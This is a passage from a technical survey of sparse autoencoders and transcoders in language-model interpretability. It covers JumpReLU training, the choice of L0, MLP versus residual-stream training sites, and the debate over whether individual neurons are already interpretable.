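where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. The first term in the brackets, averaged over tokens just above and just below the threshold, estimates $R$. Counting the tokens in the window and dividing by $N\varepsilon$ estimates the density $p(\theta)$.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1, the bandwidth is 0.1, and five tokens in a batch of 1,000 have pre-activations between 0.95 and 1.05. If the first term averages 0.6 on those five and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the gradient is $5\times0.2/(1000\times0.1) = 0.01$, and the threshold falls slightly. The other 995 tokens contribute nothing. A narrower window would give a noisier estimate because it would contain fewer tokens, while a wider one would include tokens too far from the threshold to be relevant.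 Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites after they rescaled the activation vectors to a standard size.

In this set-up, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder weights learn only from the reconstruction error. In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe that lets gradients pass through the threshold to the other parameters as well. It replaces the L0 count with $\sum_i\tanh(c\,f_i\|d_i\|_2)$, where $c$ is a constant. With $c = 4$ and $\|d_i\|_2 = 1$, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the penalty and an activation of 1 adds 0.999, so further growth adds almost nothing. Anthropic had already tried a tanh penalty to counter shrinkage in an early note in its Transformer Circuits Thread. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the 2025 recipe at first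 attracted little notice, and most practitioners used BatchTopK because it was easier to train.

### Hitting a target and removing dense latents

With a penalty of $\lambda\|f\|_0$, the researcher learns L0 only after training and may need several attempts to get the desired value. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, use a quadratic penalty around a target $L^\star$ instead:

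$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\|f\|_0-L^\star\big)^2.$$

Its slope with respect to the number of active latents is $4\lambda(\|f\|_0-L^\star)/L^\star$. If the target is 100, the slope is zero at 100 active latents and $\lambda$ at 125. At 80 it is $-0.8\lambda$, which pushes the number back up. McDougall and colleagues write that the slope roughly matches the linear penalty's slope at twice the target, but the formula as printed gives $4\lambda$ there.

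Methods that reduce shrinkage tend to produce dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. *Jumping Ahead* reports that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of the latents in dictionaries of about 131,000.

A latent's firing frequency is the average of its on-off indicator over a batch, so the straight-through estimator also provides a gradient for the frequency. McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty that targets only high-frequency latents. With an aggressive setting, no latent in their residual-stream SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens across 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

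It isn't obvious that every SAE should avoid dense latents. *Gemma Scope 2* found that latents with higher frequencies were only slightly less interpretable. An earlier comparison in the Transformer Circuits Thread described dense latents as a problem at high L0, but found that SAEs with low L0 had latents at least comparable in quality to those of standard SAEs. Removing dense latents may also worsen reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that Gated SAEs already reconstruct almost as well as is possible without them. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage comes from having dense latents.

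### How the methods compare

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by plotting L0 against either the squared reconstruction error or the rise in the transformer's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation vector.

| Methods | Model and site | Latents | L0 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, ReLU | Gemma 7B, layer 20: residual stream, MLP output, attention output | 131,072 (ReLU: 50% more) | 2 to 200 | Gated has the smaller rise in loss | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
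| TopK, Gated, ReLU | GPT-2 small, layer 8: residual stream | 131,072 | Range of values | TopK has the smallest rise in loss | Gao and colleagues |
| JumpReLU, TopK, Gated | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31: residual stream, MLP output, attention output | About 131,000 | Range of values | JumpReLU equals or slightly beats TopK, and beats Gated | *Jumping Ahead* |
| BatchTopK, TopK | GPT-2 small, layer 8: residual stream | 3,072 to 24,576 | 32 | BatchTopK is mostly better on both measures | Bussmann and colleagues |
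| BatchTopK, JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, layer 8: residual stream | 12,288 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK is better on both measures | Bussmann and colleagues |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12: residual stream | 16,384 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK has less error throughout, but the smaller rise in loss only at 16 | Bussmann and colleagues |

The newer methods improve greatly on ReLU with an L1 penalty. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, even against ReLU SAEs with 50% more latents. The newer methods differ much less from one another, and in each row the team that ran the comparison had proposed the winning method or adapted it for language models. Matching L0 is also difficult, and Bussmann and colleagues could only adjust JumpReLU's penalty until its L0 was close to theirs.

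SAEs with better reconstruction haven't had clearly more interpretable latents. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated paper, raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 7B. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Jumping Ahead*, five raters judged 405 latents and gave similar ratings to all three methods.

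### Choosing L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct L0, and that SAEs with a higher or lower L0 learn the wrong directions. This contradicts the impression given by plots of L0 against reconstruction, that any reasonably low L0 is acceptable and the researcher simply trades one quantity for the other.

Setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high. For example, an SAE limited to one latent per input might have to represent two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur together in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. If the latent's direction matches the first feature exactly, the error is 0 when that feature occurs alone and 1 when both occur, for an average of 0.4 over all inputs. If the direction instead mixes the first and second features in the proportion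 0.6 to 0.4, the error is about 0.31 when the first occurs alone and 0.08 when both occur. The average is then 0.154, less than half that of the correct direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for TopK SAEs with tied weights and perpendicular features. If some inputs have more than $k$ active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training does not settle there, wherever it starts. They observed this with five artificial features, two of which were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. But when they started another at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, its latents for four of the features took on part of the fifth. The added part was positive when the fifth feature tended to occur with the others and negative when it tended not to. In the same way, a latent for French poetry in a language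 model might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better than the right one on a plot of L0 against reconstruction. This is a problem for all the comparisons in the table, because they show which method reconstructs best at a given L0, and at a low L0 an SAE can reconstruct better by mixing features.

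An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features but still learned many correct latents, while one with an L0 of 5 learned none. Errors caused by a low L0 were hard to undo. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary. Their measure is the average overlap between decoder directions, over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

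$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|.$$

If many latents absorb part of the same common feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that read only a few latents also performed best at roughly that L0, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the estimated correct L0 is 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs surveyed were below 100.

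A proof, the artificial data and the classifiers together make a strong case against a very low L0. The case for 200 in particular is weaker, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ in layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range above the rise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this metric more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. The right L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. When they gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6.

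A single L0 may not suit all the latents of one SAE either. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some BatchTopK latents seemed to have become cleaner while others mixed features, as if L0 were too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the classification tasks at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. On the artificial data, the L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of $\lambda$.

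Results on other measures are mixed. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that as $k$ increased, classifiers using a single latent improved and then got worse, while explanations based on token patterns fitted less well. In Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction with no significant effect on interpretability scores. An analyst may still prefer fewer latents per token, but they are of little use if each one stands for a mixture of features.

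Current releases use different methods. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists TopK for Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, and JumpReLU for both Gemma Scope collections and its own SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. BatchTopK is still used in research, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also switches to a fixed threshold after training. The target L0 is between 10 and 150 for the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, and 80 or 160 for those of He and colleagues. In the smallest Qwen3 model they studied, raising the target from 80 to 160 barely changed the reconstruction error but generally reduced the harm to the model's predictions.

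## Training on the MLP: hidden activations and outputs

An "MLP SAE" can be trained on either the MLP's hidden activations or its output. Bricken and colleagues used the hidden activations, which are the neurons' values after the ReLU. Most later SAEs described this way use the output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The two sites are only one matrix multiplication apart, but the choice between them affects the size of the SAE, the meaning of its decoder directions and how easily one can trace a latent back to the text. Some researchers now prefer transcoders, which approximate the whole MLP, and others argue that the neurons are interpretable enough without a learned dictionary.

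### Size and lost information

Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer has 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. An SAE with 4,096 latents has about 4.2 million encoder and decoder weights if it is trained on the hidden activations ($2\times4096\times512$), and about 1.0 million if it is trained on the MLP output ($2\times4096\times128$).

The output is shorter because the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ discards information. A small example has three neurons and two outputs:

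$$W_{\text{down}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden vectors $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ have different active neurons but produce the same output, $(1,1)$, so they have the same effect on the rest of the transformer. Replacing one with the other still increases the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on the hidden activations. In the one-layer model that Nanda studied, with 2,048 neurons and 512 entries in the residual stream, 75% of the dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. A significant part of the SAE's encoder and decoder weights lay in those dimensions. Nanda therefore suggested training on the MLP output, and guessed that multiplying by $W_{\text{down}}$ would not change the features much.

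An encoder that reads the MLP output also has to deal with more interference, because random directions overlap more in the smaller space. The cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 in 512 dimensions and about 0.09 in 128. Later layers of the transformer have the same difficulty, because they have access only to the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream, not to its hidden activations.

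### What a decoder direction means

At the hidden layer, a decoder direction $d_i$ is a pattern over neurons. Each entry is the amount by which the latent raises or lowers a neuron's reconstructed activation. Some entries are negative even though ReLU activations never are, because the decoder starts from a bias. Finding out what the latent does to the model requires computing $W_{\text{down}}\,d_i$, the vector that the pattern adds to the residual stream.

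Bricken and colleagues then multiply this vector by an approximation of the final layer normalisation and by the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. For a latent that fires on Arabic script, the tokens whose scores rise most are Arabic characters and fragments of them. The calculation is nearly exact in a one-layer model because no other layer follows the MLP. In a deeper model, later layers also take the vector as input and may change its effect.

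At the MLP output, a latent's decoder direction is a vector in the residual stream's coordinates, so one can compare it directly with the weights of later layers. But different combinations of neurons can produce the same direction. In the example above, a latent with the direction $(1,1)$ could correspond to the joint activity of the first two neurons or to the activity of the third alone.

Where researchers take the output also matters. Gemma 3 applies RMSNorm to the output before adding it to the stream, dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. McDougall and colleagues train their MLP SAEs on the normalized vector, which is what the layer adds to the stream. Because of the division, doubling every neuron's activation would leave this vector unchanged, and each neuron's contribution depends on how active the others are.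 Models without this step, such as Llama, add $W_{\text{down}}\,h$ to the stream directly, so "MLP output" SAEs for Gemma and Llama decompose slightly different vectors.

### Transcoders

An SAE trained on the MLP output describes what the layer adds to the residual stream, but not which part of the layer's input caused it. The encoder is applied to the output, so a latent's encoder row shows only how to recognise a contribution after the MLP has made it. Tracing that contribution back to the input requires going through the MLP's neurons, and the set of active neurons changes from token to token.

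A transcoder avoids this by learning to do the MLP's job. Its encoder reads the vector $x$ that enters the MLP, after layer normalisation, and its decoder predicts the vector $m$ that comes out:

$$f=\sigma(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat m = W_d f+b_d,\qquad \mathcal L(x)=\|m-\hat m\|_2^2.$$

The activation function $\sigma$ is a sparse one used in SAEs, such as TopK or JumpReLU. If the function needs a sparsity penalty, one is added to the loss. In effect, a transcoder is a much wider MLP with few active units. Each latent has an encoder row, which shows which inputs from the stream activate it, and a decoder direction, which shows what it adds to the stream.

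This makes it easier to follow a computation across layers. Suppose latent $i$ in one layer has decoder vector $d_i$ and fires with strength $f_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder row $w_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the pre-activation of $j$ on the same token is $f_i\,(w_j\cdot d_i)$, apart from the normalisation's scale factor. The dot product $w_j\cdot d_i$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Connections between tokens are also linear if the attention pattern is held fixed. Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea to the outputs of several layers at once.

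Sparsity limits what a transcoder can imitate. With 32 active latents, small changes in the input can move the output in at most 32 independent directions, while an MLP with hundreds of active neurons can move it in many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a skip connection, a learned matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

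$$\hat m = W_d f+b_d+W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

The linear skip connection represents the part of the MLP that behaves linearly, leaving the latents to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues give another reason to use it. If a feature is spread over several layers, part of a layer's work may be to rotate or rescale what earlier layers wrote, and a linear map describes this more faithfully than a set of new latents. However, no latent accounts for what passes through the skip connection. *Gemma Scope 2* includes transcoders with and without a skip connection for every layer of Gemma 3.

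Paulo and colleagues trained transcoders, skip transcoders and MLP-output SAEs with the same TopK activation and data. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent from 40 examples and used it to judge which of 100 other examples activated the latent. Half of the 100 did, so guessing would give a detection score of 50%. The loss columns below show the percentage rise in the studied model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the MLP output.

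| Model | Latents | $k$ | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip transcoder | Loss: SAE | Loss: transcoder | Loss: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
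| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every model, and their descriptions remained more accurate on weak activations. Plain transcoders were easier to describe than SAEs but harmed predictions more. The greater harm is not surprising, because an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute it. Oddly, the plain transcoder with 64 active latents did more harm than the one with 32, which suggests that training went better in some runs than in others.

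The skip connection therefore accounts for the advantage in loss, and it is a dense matrix with no counterpart in the SAE. The advantage in detection is harder to attribute to the skip connection, since plain transcoders have it too. Paulo and colleagues recommend replacing SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders. This is good advice for researchers who want to know what an MLP computes, although a transcoder can match the MLP's outputs without using the same intermediate steps. The two methods performed about equally well on simple classification tasks that used the latents as inputs.

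### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

The MLP already has a dictionary of its own. If $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, its output is

$$m=b_{\text{down}}+\sum_i h_i\,w_i,$$

which has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with neurons in place of latents. This dictionary is exact and needs no training. It is also overcomplete, because there are commonly four neurons for each dimension of the stream. A learned dictionary is an improvement only if fewer of its units are active at once or if they are easier to describe.

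Early evidence favoured learned dictionaries over individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic text that has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In a replication, Nanda counted the neurons needed to describe each decoder direction, leaving out latents that almost never fired. A single neuron dominated 3.9% of the directions, and another 4.0% were concentrated on about ten neurons. The remaining 92.1% were dense, which Nanda defined as having less than 35% of their squared length in the top ten neurons.

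The dense group can include directions that depend heavily on a few neurons, since the ten largest entries in a random direction with 2,048 entries would hold only about 5% of the squared length. Nanda also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest, and found it above the random level for almost all the latents, so individual neurons do matter to the dictionary. Nanda could not rule out that the true directions are much sparser and that the SAE adds noise to them.

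### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the later evidence against neurons as units of analysis came from confusing the MLP's hidden activations with its outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with SAEs treated the coordinates of the MLP output as "neurons", although only the hidden activations have a privileged basis.

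Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They set every unit outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but at first they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. After the team changed how it ranked units by importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which was comparable to SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

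The same approach worked on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It selected 257 neurons for this example, and the team picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, changing one neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. These effects are good evidence that these neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but they provide little evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

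### The case that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the vision model Inception v1 had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and data but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things to save space.

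Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one pattern comes to respond to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The neuron for cats and cars may have a similar explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both.

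In current language models, one has to consider the two signs of a neuron's activation separately. Instead of a ReLU, these models usually have gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input:

$$h_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. When the gate reading $g_i\cdot x$ is strongly positive, the neuron can have a large activation of either sign, so it can add its output vector $w_i$ to the stream or subtract it. When the gate reading is negative, SiLU stays between about $-0.28$ and 0 and lets little through. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, note that the four combinations of signs can have quite different functions. Goodfire calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its poles.

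Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023. Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen3-32B percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge might not call that one job.

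Reactions were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

### Goodfire's measurements

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced the circuits in which each neuron takes part and grouped its uses into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic.

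AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible replacement could. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

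The 95% comes from an easy comparison, because random text is rarely close to a neuron's subject. The description "legal text" could do well even if the neuron fires only on contracts. The simulation is a harder test because it depends on predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each token and on the consequences for the model. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that these account for most of the neurons' influence.

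### How sparse the neurons are

The sparsity result comes from one model, and two features of the set-up make it look stronger than it is. The experiment did not alter the shared expert, an additional expert that is active on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that when this expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

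The router may also make the neurons seem more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling.

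The same post measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is roughly 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers, while the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* have a target of 10 to 150 active latents per site. The comparison is only approximate because the SAEs' reconstructions also raise the loss, but the difference is large enough to give learned dictionaries a clear advantage in sparsity.

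The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits don't contradict this. They account for the model's preference between two forms of a verb, whereas preserving everything the model predicts on ordinary text takes thousands of neurons per layer. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts may have made newer models sparser. If so, the one-layer models of 2023 were not representative of newer models.

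### Describable neurons and distributed concepts

Nanda's finding and Goodfire's can both be true, because Nanda asked how many neurons it takes to express a latent, while Goodfire asked what each neuron does. If 30 neurons each respond to a different aspect of Arabic text, each may have a clear description even though a latent for Arabic in general is spread over all 30.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They also judged neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them, which can show what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and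 the writer of the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This way of judging can make a neuron look simpler than it is, because a neuron that adds the same vector in two unrelated situations counts as having one meaning. That is reasonable for predicting the effect of changing the neuron, but less helpful for inferring from its activity what the text is about.

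It is also unclear whether neurons are as easy to describe as latents. Paulo and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which SAE latents scored much better than neurons on automated tests, even when only the most active neurons in a layer counted. Goodfire's agents write better descriptions than the models available then, but they would presumably describe latents better too. A fair comparison would use the same agents and texts for both.

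The choice of texts could matter a great deal. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation should be able to predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons and latents that look simple on ordinary text may behave differently on such inputs.

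Neurons can already do some of what researchers train dictionaries to do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and effects, without labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

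## Training on the residual stream

An SAE trained on an MLP output describes what one layer adds to the residual stream, while an SAE trained on the stream itself describes the running total. After layer $\ell$, the stream for one token is

$$x^{(\ell)} = e+\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\big(a^{(j)}+m^{(j)}\big),$$

where $e$ is the token's starting vector, and $a^{(j)}$ and $m^{(j)}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers in layer $j$. After eight layers this is a sum of 17 vectors, and the SAE has to describe them all together. The stream is therefore a good place to see what information the model has at that point, but a poor place to see which layer the information came from.

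### Present here or written here

Suppose that the MLP in layer 2 adds $3u$ to the residual stream whenever the text is French, where $u$ is a unit vector, and that no other layer adds anything along $u$. The stream then contains $3u$ after every later layer, so an SAE trained on the stream after layer 8 can have a latent for French even though layer 8 didn't write the feature. An SAE trained on the MLP output of layer 8 can't learn this feature, because that output has no component along $u$. In general, a latent in the residual stream shows that a feature is present at that layer, but it takes a latent in the MLP output to show that the layer's MLP wrote it.

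A layer can also erase a feature. If the stream contains $3u$ on French text and the MLP in layer 8 adds $-3u$, an SAE trained on the MLP's output may have a latent that fires strongly on French text, even though the stream after layer 8 no longer contains the feature.

For monitoring or steering a model, what usually matters is whether a feature is present in the stream, because later layers can only use what is there. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, so reconstruction errors there harm predictions more than errors in a single sublayer's output. Explaining how the model computed something, however, requires knowing where each part was added to the stream.

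The weights give a partial answer to that question. The dot product of a latent's encoder row $w$ with the stream splits into one term for each sublayer, plus one for the starting vector:

$$w\cdot x^{(\ell)} = w\cdot e+\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\big(w\cdot a^{(j)}+w\cdot m^{(j)}\big).$$

In the first example, with $w=u$, the MLP in layer 2 contributes 3 and every other sublayer contributes 0. The split is exact, but it doesn't explain why layer 2 wrote the feature. In a real model, many sublayers would also contribute small amounts through interference.

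### Why the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden activations, which Anthropic had used before, so the SAEs needed less compute. The MLP output would have had the same advantage.

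Another reason to train on the residual stream was cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. The training loss often doesn't depend on which layer computes a feature, or on whether a single layer does. Suppose the MLPs in layers 4, 5 and 6 each add the vector $u$ to the stream on French text. Each MLP's output contains only $u$, which an SAE trained on that output may miss if other contributions are larger. After layer 6, the stream contains $3u$, so a single latent can represent the whole feature.

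Training on the residual stream solves only part of the problem, because after layer 5 the stream contains only $2u$, and an SAE trained there can't show that layer 6 will add more. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider cross-layer superposition a fundamental difficulty. They believe that many features in large models are spread across layers, but did not measure how many.

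They also expected middle layers to contain abstract features. Many of the latents they found respond to the same concept in several languages, and even in images, although they trained the SAEs only on text. One latent responds both to code with security vulnerabilities and to discussions of them. Because they studied only one layer, these findings don't show that middle layers have more abstract features than other layers.

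Researchers have trained SAEs at different depths. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained its SAEs for GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the model. McDougall and colleagues trained their widest dictionaries at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth of each Gemma 3 model.

The best layer also depends on the purpose. He et al. wanted a latent that would make Qwen3-1.7B refuse requests. They first looked for the layer and direction whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests, excluding the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the words of a refusal. They chose layer 18 of 28.

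### How latents differ with depth

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom trained one SAE for each of the model's 12 layers, all with the same width and sparsity penalty, which gave an early layer-by-layer view. A typical latent in layer 2 fires on the letter "c" where the tokeniser has split it from the rest of a word. One in layer 5 fires on short stretches of thanks or apology, and one in layer 10 fires on violence and conflict. These examples are hand-picked, and layer 2 also has a latent for presidents.

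The statistics for the whole dictionaries are more informative:

| Layer | Average active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% |
| 6 | 50 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% |

Part of the rise in active latents comes from the training set-up. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, and doubling a vector's length quadruples its squared error but only doubles its L1 penalty. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty therefore has less effect in later layers. But a weaker penalty should also improve reconstruction, and the variance explained fell instead, so the later layers of GPT-2 Small seem harder to describe with a few directions.

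*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives the most systematic account of how latents vary with depth, based on attention sublayers. The study inspected the ten latents most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. In layers 0 to 3, most latents responded to single tokens, pairs of tokens and other syntactic features. Latents in layers 4 to 9 covered more complex grammatical and semantic groups, and those in the last layers were less abstract again. This supports choosing a middle layer, although the judgements were informal and covered only what attention writes to the residual stream, which is part of the stream's contents.

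Later layers are not always harder for SAEs. For Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that. SAEs on the MLP outputs followed a similar pattern. He and colleagues suggest that features mix more strongly in layers 2 to 4, but they didn't test this explanation.

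### The same content in every layer

If layer 2 writes a feature to the residual stream and nothing erases it, the feature is present in every later layer, and SAEs trained separately on those layers each have to learn it. Bloom's 12 SAEs have about 295,000 latents in total, and Bloom suggests searching for latents that track the same variable in nearby layers. Lieberum and colleagues note that many of the more than 30 million latents in their main release probably overlap.

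This repetition takes a lot of computation. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more computation than training the model did. The repetition also leaves researchers with several descriptions of what may be one variable and no simple way to match them. McDougall and colleagues list matching latents across adjacent layers as an open problem.

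Repetition also complicates interventions at several layers. In the French example, subtracting $3u$ after layer 8 removes the feature from that layer and every later layer that only carries it. If a researcher then finds a second latent for French in layer 12 and subtracts $3u$ there too, the stream is left with $-3u$, which may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

### One SAE for all layers

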